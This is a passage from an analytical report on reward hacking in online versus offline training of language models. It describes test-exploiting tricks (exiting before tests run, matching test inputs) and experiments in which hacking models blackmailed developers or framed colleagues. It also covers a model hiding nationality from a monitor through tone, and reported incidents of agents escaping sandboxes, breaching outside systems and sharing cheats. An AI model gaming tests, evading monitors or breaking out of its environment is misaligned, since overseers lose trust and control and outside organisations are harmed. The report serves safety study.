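This is reassuring about random mistakes but much less so about exploits. The analysis gives all wrong answers the same chance of passing, whereas an exploit is a wrong answer that passes far more often than others. Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers, 10% of ordinary wrong answers and every answer that uses a certain trick. If tricks make up 1% of wrong answers, $J$ is 0.79. But the trick gets a higher average reward than a correct answer, so training favours it. Once tricks make up more than 89% of wrong answers, $J$ is negative. A developer who measured the verifier's error rates before training would have seen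 no problem. Rad and colleagues allow for error rates that change during training, but in that case the current value of $J$ gives only the current direction of learning.

A verifier that accepts every correct answer doesn't solve this either, because the trick and the correct solution then earn the same reward. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, when several kinds of answer are equally good, GRPO converges on whichever was most likely at the start. On a hard problem, that may well be the trick. If a model solves a problem 0.1% of the time and tries the trick 1% of the time, a group of 16 answers contains a correct solution about 1.6% of the time and the trick about 15% of the time. A trick that works on every training problem, such as a command that ends the program before its tests run, has a further advantage because every success reinforces the same behavior, while a correct solution fits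 only one problem.

Training can also exploit errors in rewards that combine several measures. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, mentions a run whose reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

A verifier can also score answers correctly without checking the reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzle. They cut the model's reasoning short at each token and measured how much its probability of giving the final answer changed. If the probability barely changes, the answer was in effect fixed before the reasoning began. They also asked a second model to work out the answer from the reasoning without seeing the question.

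Training raised accuracy, but the reasoning became less important to the model's answer on 19 of the 40 tasks and less sufficient for a reader to reach the answer on 17. By the end of training, the reasoning had almost no influence on the answer on 18 tasks. On matrix puzzles, the model's answers improved while its reasoning shrank to vague plans. The reasoning's importance and sufficiency both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

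The answers were correct, so this isn't cheating. On the tasks where reasoning mattered least, a model that Yu and colleagues trained to answer directly did about as well, so the model that wrote out its reasoning may not have needed it. Still, the result limits what Wen and colleagues' finding can support, because rewarding correct answers may make written reasoning correct more often without ensuring that the model uses it. Someone checking the reasoning for exploits could then be reading text that had little to do with the answer.

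Yu and colleagues found two ways to raise both measures. One was a small amount of supervised training on good reasoning before the reinforcement learning. The other was adding the measures to the reward, which did not reduce accuracy.

### Learning to cheat on programming tests

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to reward hack in the company's training environments became more broadly misaligned and even sabotaged safety research. Outside researchers can't inspect those environments or Claude's weights, but two groups have since run similar experiments on open models.

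In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO on 103 programming problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong, so an honest solution would tend to fail. A program could still pass by ending before the tests ran, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. The prompt described both tricks. In Rad and colleagues' terms, $J$ was negative by design. In the runs where the model learned to hack, it was doing so almost every time by the end of training, after only 24 steps.

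Misalignment on tests unrelated to programming rose as the model learned to hack, but did not rise in runs where it never learned to. In one test, the model could use blackmail to stop its developers from installing a system that would detect misalignment. In another, it could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules.

Patching the environment so that the tricks no longer worked prevented the spread. So did inoculation prompting, which means telling the model in the training prompt that hacking is acceptable in this case. With inoculation prompting, the model still learned to hack, but its misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had not. The harm therefore depends partly on what the hack implies about the model's conduct, as it did in Betley and colleagues' experiments with insecure code.

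In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a less consistent effect. They trained two Olmo 3 models and two of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models on programming problems with three working exploits, and varied how the models could learn about the exploits.

| Source of knowledge about the exploits | Olmo 3 (7B and 32B) | GPT-OSS (20B and 120B) |
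|---|---|---|
| Description in the prompt, with a request not to use them | Learned to hack | Learned to hack |
| Fine-tuning on about 70,000 synthetic documents, no hint in the prompt | Learned to hack | Did not learn |
| Both | Learned to hack | Learned to hack |

A flaw in the reward affects training only once the model samples a response that exploits it. When the prompt contained no hints, Golechha and colleagues had to encourage exploration before any model learned to hack, by sampling larger groups of answers and letting each update raise a token's probability further. Harder problems also made hacking more consistent, which fits the idea that training favors exploits when correct solutions are rare. The two GPT-OSS models never learned to exploit the faulty tests, despite going through the same training.

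The resulting misalignment was severe in some tests and absent in others. One 7-billion-parameter Olmo model framed its colleague in 65% of trials, and a second run with a different random seed did so in 39%. Averaged across all tests, the misalignment rates for the two runs were 12.8% and 10.0%. The 7-billion-parameter model also became slightly more misaligned in a control run where the exploits were disabled, so hacking may not account for all of the misalignment. The two groups also disagree about inoculation prompting. According to Jose and Stastny, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from it.

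A KL penalty did not reliably stop the hacking. If the reference model would write an exploit one time in a million, making it certain adds about 14 nats of KL divergence. At the largest penalty that Golechha and colleagues used, $\beta = 0.02$, this subtracts only 0.28 from the standard objective, while passing the tests earns a reward of 4. The penalty also made the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model more likely to use an exploit while its reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem, whereas without the penalty the model reasoned openly about the exploit.

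### Cheating that enters through fixed text

In all of these experiments, someone had written the exploits down before training began. Text alone can also change how often a model cheats. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, preliminary work at Anthropic, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack but contained no examples of it. The models then hacked more often or less often, depending on the documents. Jose and Stastny also cite a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues in which training on a fixed dataset of recorded reward hacking demonstrations, without any search, led to broader misalignment.

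Training on fixed text can also make later online training more dangerous. Jose and Stastny wrote roughly 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. They hoped that a model trained on these documents would treat hacking as harmless and so not become misaligned when it learned to hack. The model's answers were favorable to reward hacking, even when challenged. But it learned to hack faster, within 10 to 15 steps in nearly every run, and became more misaligned. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to hack without being trained on the documents.

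Offline training on Golechha and colleagues' documents taught the models about exploits, and so provided coverage, but mostly did not make the models more inclined to use them. The Olmo models began to use the exploits when online reinforcement learning rewarded doing so.

Online training can also find exploits without the documents. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, PPO found by sampling that a teacher could raise its score by staying silent, which nobody had suggested. *Steering RL Training* describes a test bed for the same situation in programming, where the hack is extremely rare or undetectable in the starting model and becomes common during training. Such discoveries are likely because online training draws so many samples. DeepSeek-R1-Zero produced about 5.3 million answers in training, so an exploit with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each answer would turn up about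 five times even if its probability never rose. A dataset of 1,000 preference pairs would have about a 0.2% chance of containing it.

Offline DPO can reinforce an exploit only if the data already contains the exploit, or something that shares its features, and the recorded judgments favour it. Training may still move probability to an unrecorded exploit through leaks or shared features, as it did to the unseen paths in the tree. But the DPO loss doesn't include the high score that the exploit would earn, so earning that score doesn't reinforce the exploit in later steps.

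### Cheating rates in current models

Some current models still cheat often, while others rarely do. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines its figures with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same results.

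| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These rates don't isolate the effect of online training, because the models also differ in size, data, training environments and safety training. Their developers don't publish enough detail to separate these causes. Google DeepMind's three models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. The low rates show that a capable model doesn't have to cheat often, at least in tests like these.

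Measured rates can also understate cheating. AISI uses an automated monitor to read everything a model does during cybersecurity tests, and treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

A model's surroundings, as well as its training, affect whether it cheats. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to copy. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Cheating also carried over to a new problem with no shared record, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated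 again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

No model's parameters changed in these experiments. One agent's discovery gave the others an exploit they would seldom have tried themselves, much as a hint in the prompt did for the models in Golechha and colleagues' training runs.

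## The argument that avoiding exploration is a safety feature

Online training can find exploits because it draws so many samples, so a developer might regard the lack of exploration in offline training as a protection. At its strongest, the argument has four premises:

1. A model trained offline stays near behaviour that people have seen and judged.
2. The most dangerous strategies are ones that nobody wrote down, and models find them by search.
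3. Exploration can do harm while it happens.
4. What a developer loses by not exploring is tolerable.

The argument doesn't require offline training to be harmless. It requires offline training to be safer than the online alternative, at an acceptable price.

### Staying near judged behaviour

Offline training offers three protections, and a method can have some of them without the others. It does no search, so it can't find a high-scoring exploit and repeatedly reinforce it. The responses exist before training, so someone can read them and remove the bad ones. The model's outputs during training also don't affect the data it learns from next.

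| Training | Search for high-scoring responses | Can people read the responses before the model learns from them? | Can the model's behaviour change its later training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on pairs that other models wrote | None | Yes | No |
| DPO on the best and worst of many graded samples | One round, before training | Yes | No |
| Online training with a person approving every response | Continual | Yes | Yes |
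| Online training with an automatic grader | Continual | Rarely | Yes |

Offline training does not explore, which removes one way for a model to learn bad behaviour. But it can still produce behaviour absent from its data, and it can overoptimise without sampling anything.

Inspection helps only if someone reads the data, and large datasets take a long time to read. At two minutes a pair, reading the 66,000 preference pairs behind DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness scores would take 2,200 hours, or about a year of full-time work. Reading the pairs also doesn't show how training on them will change a model. Razin and colleagues' safety pairs would probably have passed a careful reading, since their labels favoured refusals, yet DPO on those pairs made models refuse less. A defender of offline training can reply that a fixed dataset lets the developer train a model, test it, change the data and train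 again, knowing exactly what changed.

A fixed dataset also prevents a feedback loop in which a model's behaviour influences its later training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes such a loop in reinforcement learning runs from May and June 2026. Agents left messages for one another in a shared software service, although OpenAI had not enabled communication between them. Other agents found and used the messages, so one agent's behaviour affected other agents' attempts, which were then used for training. Severe cases of this communication became more common during one run. But mistakes in a fixed dataset also persist. If annotators preferred flattery, for example, they will not see new responses that might lead them to reconsider.

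Avoiding exploration also does not remove harmful behavior learned in pretraining. A pretrained model was trained on text about fraud, threats and malicious software, and it can produce harmful responses that nobody collected for judgment. Suppose the reference model gives dangerous advice in one of every 1,000 answers to a certain kind of request, and the preference data contain no such requests. The DPO loss has no term for those answers, and keeping the policy near the reference model preserves them. An online run that sampled 16 answers to each of 1,000 such requests would produce about 16 dangerous ones for a grader to mark down.

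Safety training with DPO often works, and a developer can cover such requests offline by adding comparisons about them, but someone has to think of the category first. Online training has a milder form of the same problem, because it needs prompts that bring out the behaviour and a grader that recognises it.

### Strategies that nobody wrote down

In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who developed training from human feedback at OpenAI and recently joined its board, said in a Toronto lecture that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), a report on the lecture, explains the concern that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading as they become more complex.

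Christiano's example was a safety evaluation by AISI. A Claude agent posted malicious code on a software-sharing site to complete its task, and a human maintainer stood in its way. The agent hid what it had done and created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to support its request. This behavior is alarming, but it doesn't fit the premise well. People have described the use of false accounts many times, so the model didn't need exploration to learn about it. Training may have made the model more willing to use them.

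OpenAI's July incident fits the argument better. Its agents escaped a test environment by combining several previously unknown security flaws, a route that no training text could have described in full. But they found that route by searching during an evaluation, and avoiding exploration in training doesn't prevent a model from exploring afterwards. A model trained only on recorded examples of skilled, persistent work might carry out a similar search.

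Training probably still mattered. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model in the incident and found that the agents had increasingly looked for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools. Training reinforced this behaviour, and OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more inclined to do the same in evaluations.

It may be possible to keep the search and change what training reinforces. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose such a method at Google DeepMind. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which at least two actions earn a high reward together that neither could earn alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at step $i$ to maximise the expected value of

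$$r_i + \gamma\, r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

so an early action gets credit for rewards that arrive later. MONA maximises only

$$r^{I}_i + r^{A}_i$$

where $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer gives this approval without seeing how the action turns out. The agent can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look useful to the overseer.

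One MONA experiment used a small grid on which an agent pushes blocks into a hole. The agent earns 1 for each block and loses 0.01 per move. A camera ends the task when it detects a block going in, so an agent that first obstructs the camera's view can score twice. If this takes ten extra moves, ordinary training credits the detour with a net gain of 0.9. MONA training credits the first extra move with only the 0.01 penalty and whatever approval the overseer gives, and the overseer has no reason to approve of obstructing the camera. In the experiment, agents that optimised over longer horizons learned to obstruct the view, and the MONA agent did not.

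The other two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. In one, the model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A grader checked whether each test was correct but not whether the tests covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and code that passed them. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate tests. MONA produced a lower measured reward and better programs. Both methods used the same grades for each step, and the model tried multi-step hacks during training under both, but only ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to keep using them. In this setting, the harm came from giving early actions credit for later reward, not from trying the hacks.

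In the remaining experiment, the model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to hide the information in its tone. For example, it summarised a Welsh teacher's finances neutrally but stressed how little money an otherwise identical English applicant had left. The MONA model scored about as well as it could without nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

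The monitor's penalty may not have taught the model to hide information. Farquhar and colleagues once reversed the sign of the penalty by accident, rewarding mentions of nationality, and the model still hid the information. They suggest that it already tended not to mention nationality before training.

MONA depends on keeping real outcomes out of the approval. When Farquhar and colleagues instead based approval on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model later made, the hidden use of nationality returned. The method also doesn't stop a hack that needs only one step, such as code that detects the test inputs and prints the expected answers. The agent still has an incentive to make the overseer approve of a bad action.

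The restriction can also rule out good actions that an overseer fails to recognise. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a winning move that looked like a blunder to experts, and an overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of January 2025, because they judged the risks limited and thought developers could probably detect and patch reward hacking before it caused catastrophic harm. OpenAI's incident weakens that reasoning, since agents breached outside systems days before the company connected the activity to its own models. Many of the steps were plainly unauthorised, so an overseer approving each one would have had grounds to object early, but only if someone had applied such oversight to every run.

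Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacks to help for the next few generations of models. But he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a summary of an interview with him. That would include avoiding exploration, if anyone proposed it as a complete solution.

### Harm while the model explores

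The field of safe exploration studies how an agent can avoid doing damage while it learns. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes exploration as taking actions that don't look best on current information but teach the agent about its environment. A bad action in a video game loses points, but in the physical world it can injure someone or destroy equipment. The paper adds that exploring according to a consistent plan over a long period could do more damage than acting randomly. Language models explore this way by default, since each attempt comes from a policy that already writes coherent plans.

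For a chatbot, exploration during training poses little danger. A sampled answer usually goes only to a grader, so a dangerous recipe hurts nobody unless someone takes it out of the training system. The danger grows when a model can run code, send messages or reach the internet.

Several companies' agents have gone beyond their intended limits, but most of the disclosed harm to outsiders happened during evaluation. After OpenAI's July incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, each involving a security exercise, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to an organisation's systems. At that rate, a million runs would still produce about 21 incidents. OpenAI has disclosed separate incidents in evaluations that outside organisations ran with reduced safeguards.

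In another episode, reported by Fortune (2026), OpenAI's agents spent about two months using a largely dormant German programming wiki, where they shared ways to cheat on evaluation tasks. It is unclear at what stage this happened, but Willison, a software developer who studied the messages, describes the agents as being in training and suggests that reinforcement learning may have taught later agents which wiki to use.

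| Episode | Stage | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI research models, May and June 2026 | Reinforcement learning | Agents exchanged unauthorised messages and reached the internet |
| OpenAI models, July 2026 | Internal security evaluation, reduced safeguards | Agents breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and parts of OpenAI's research systems |
| Claude models, three incidents | Security evaluation in a partner's environment | Claude gained access to three organisations' systems |
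| Other OpenAI incidents | Security evaluation by third parties, reduced safeguards | Models reached the public internet |
| OpenAI agents on the German wiki | Accounts differ | Agents shared answers to tasks |

Training offline would not have removed the need for these evaluations. A developer has to find out what a capable model can do however it was trained, and a security test deliberately gives the model a chance to break into something. The May and June training runs do support the premise, because the agents broke rules while learning, and what they learned may have carried over into July.

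The July evaluation also shows why exploring on hard problems is risky. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Exploration can help most on tasks that a model almost never solves, but a shortcut may be much easier to find than a solution on those tasks.

How much harm follows depends heavily on the safeguards around the model. OpenAI later found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the same software and instructions as in ChatGPT. Similarly, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) discusses two self-driving car accidents in which US investigators focused more on missing safety measures than on the technical failure itself. In one case, they blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

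The law on such harm is unsettled. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them in December. The EU's AI Act exempts research, and legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers incidents during internal testing.

### When exploring makes a model safer

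Avoiding exploration can greatly limit a model's capability, especially when a verifier could have graded new solutions, but a developer might accept that loss for safety. The claim that avoiding exploration is safer is harder to defend if exploration makes the model safer by exposing mistakes that no recorded example contains.

Imitation learning offers the clearest example. A model that copies an expert learns what to do in situations the expert reached. After one mistake, it may be in a situation the expert never faced, where it is more likely to make another. Suppose it makes a first mistake with probability $\epsilon$ at each step and, in the worst case, never recovers. Over $T$ steps, the expected number of wrong steps is

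$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(1-(1-\epsilon)^t\big) \;\approx\; \tfrac12\, T^2 \epsilon$$

when $T\epsilon$ is small. With an error rate of 0.1%, a 100-step task has about 4.9 wrong steps, and a 200-step task has about 18.8. If the model recovered after each mistake, the totals would be 0.1 and 0.2, because the error would grow only as $T\epsilon$.

DAgger, an algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced, trains the model to recover. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) describes its loop. In round $t$, a mixture of the expert $\pi_E$ and the learner $\hat\pi_t$ acts:

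$$\pi_t = m_t\, \pi_E + (1-m_t)\, \hat\pi_t$$

The expert then labels every situation this mixture reached with the action the expert would have taken, and the learner trains on the labels from all rounds so far. As $m_t$ falls, more of the situations come from the learner's own mistakes. If the expert can recover from those mistakes with limited additional error, the total error can grow in proportion to $T\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ now measures errors in situations the learner reaches. Ross and colleagues showed that DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros.

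The same idea may help explain why Xu and colleagues' model became safer when DPO trained it on its own new responses instead of a public dataset. Those responses included the unsafe answers that the model still gave, so the grader could score them.

DAgger doesn't transfer directly to text. Its expert has to supply the right next action, so a person would have to continue thousands of half-finished, flawed answers. A preference label shows only which of two answers is better, and a verifier may show only that the whole answer failed. A stronger model can serve as the expert, but the learner then picks up that model's faults. Text also rarely has one correct next token. A model that chooses a different but equally good word hasn't made a mistake, so the $T^2\epsilon$ estimate can greatly exaggerate the damage.

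Recovery can also be easier or harder in text than on a racetrack. A model can notice a wrong step in a proof and correct it in the next sentence, but an agent cannot take back a leaked password. To learn to recover from such an action, the agent has to reach that situation somewhere, so it still needs a safe way to explore.

Online training may also preserve more of what the model already knows. Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that online reinforcement learning makes models forget less. The standard objective suggests one possible reason. Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 25% of the time. The nearest policy that always answers correctly keeps the model's correct answers in their original proportions, and its KL divergence from the reference model is $\ln 4$, or about 1.4. If a dataset instead contains one correct answer that the reference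 model gives only once in 10,000 attempts, a policy that always gives this answer has a divergence of about 9.2. Copying the dataset therefore requires a much larger change, which may affect other abilities that share the same parameters.

Online training tends to find solutions closer to the starting model because it reinforces correct answers that the model already gives. This matters for safety if an earlier stage taught the model to refuse dangerous requests, since a later stage that changes the model less may leave those refusals in place. It may also leave harmful abilities in place.

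This advantage isn't unique to online training, since an offline dataset made of the model's own correct answers would also require only a small change to the model. Online training can still damage other skills, as when online DPO on open-ended requests made a model worse at mathematics. It can also correct only the mistakes that the model makes in training. If the model behaved well whenever it recognised a training environment, its samples would give the grader nothing to correct.

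### Exploring within limits

A developer can restrict exploration to isolated environments with strong verifiers rather than ban it entirely. This works well for mathematics, because a model searching for a proof needs a proof checker but no internet access. It works much less well for an assistant that handles email and payments, because an isolated environment can only imitate the people and services the assistant will deal with.

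Isolation can also fail. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped an environment that the company had tested. The environment gave them access to a shared service for installing software, and they found previously unknown flaws in that service. More capable models need stronger isolation. Another option is to let an agent explore freely among low-risk actions and forbid riskier ones, such as permanently deleting files. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this works only where people know which actions are risky.

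A second approach uses recorded human comparisons to teach the model about tone, honesty and harm, and online training to improve skills that a program can check. People can still inspect the recorded judgments, and the model has no learned helpfulness score to exploit. But tasks that a program can check also raise questions of value. An agent may pass every test by looking up a hidden answer, and old comparisons between chat responses don't show whether it should do so.

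OpenAI is therefore expanding its use of graders that score how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders reward the model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This brings value judgments into online training. The graders can assess situations that a fixed dataset would have missed, but the model can also learn to exploit their errors.

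The remaining policy is to have a person or an automated monitor remove suspicious sampled responses before the model learns from them. This restores some of the inspection that offline data allow. Suppose 1% of responses use an exploit and the monitor catches 99% of those. Then one response in 10,000 contains an exploit that reaches training, or about 530 over a run the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, which had 5.3 million answers. If those exploits earn high rewards, training makes exploits that the monitor misses more common. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply.

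Screening also protects only the model. An agent's actions take effect immediately, so removing the record afterwards doesn't undo a breach. A monitor that can stop a run can prevent some of that harm. OpenAI found that its current monitors, which read a model's reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but they were not running on those evaluations. OpenAI now requires them for all training and evaluation in which its more capable models use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In August 2026, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while smaller runs tested the new safeguards.
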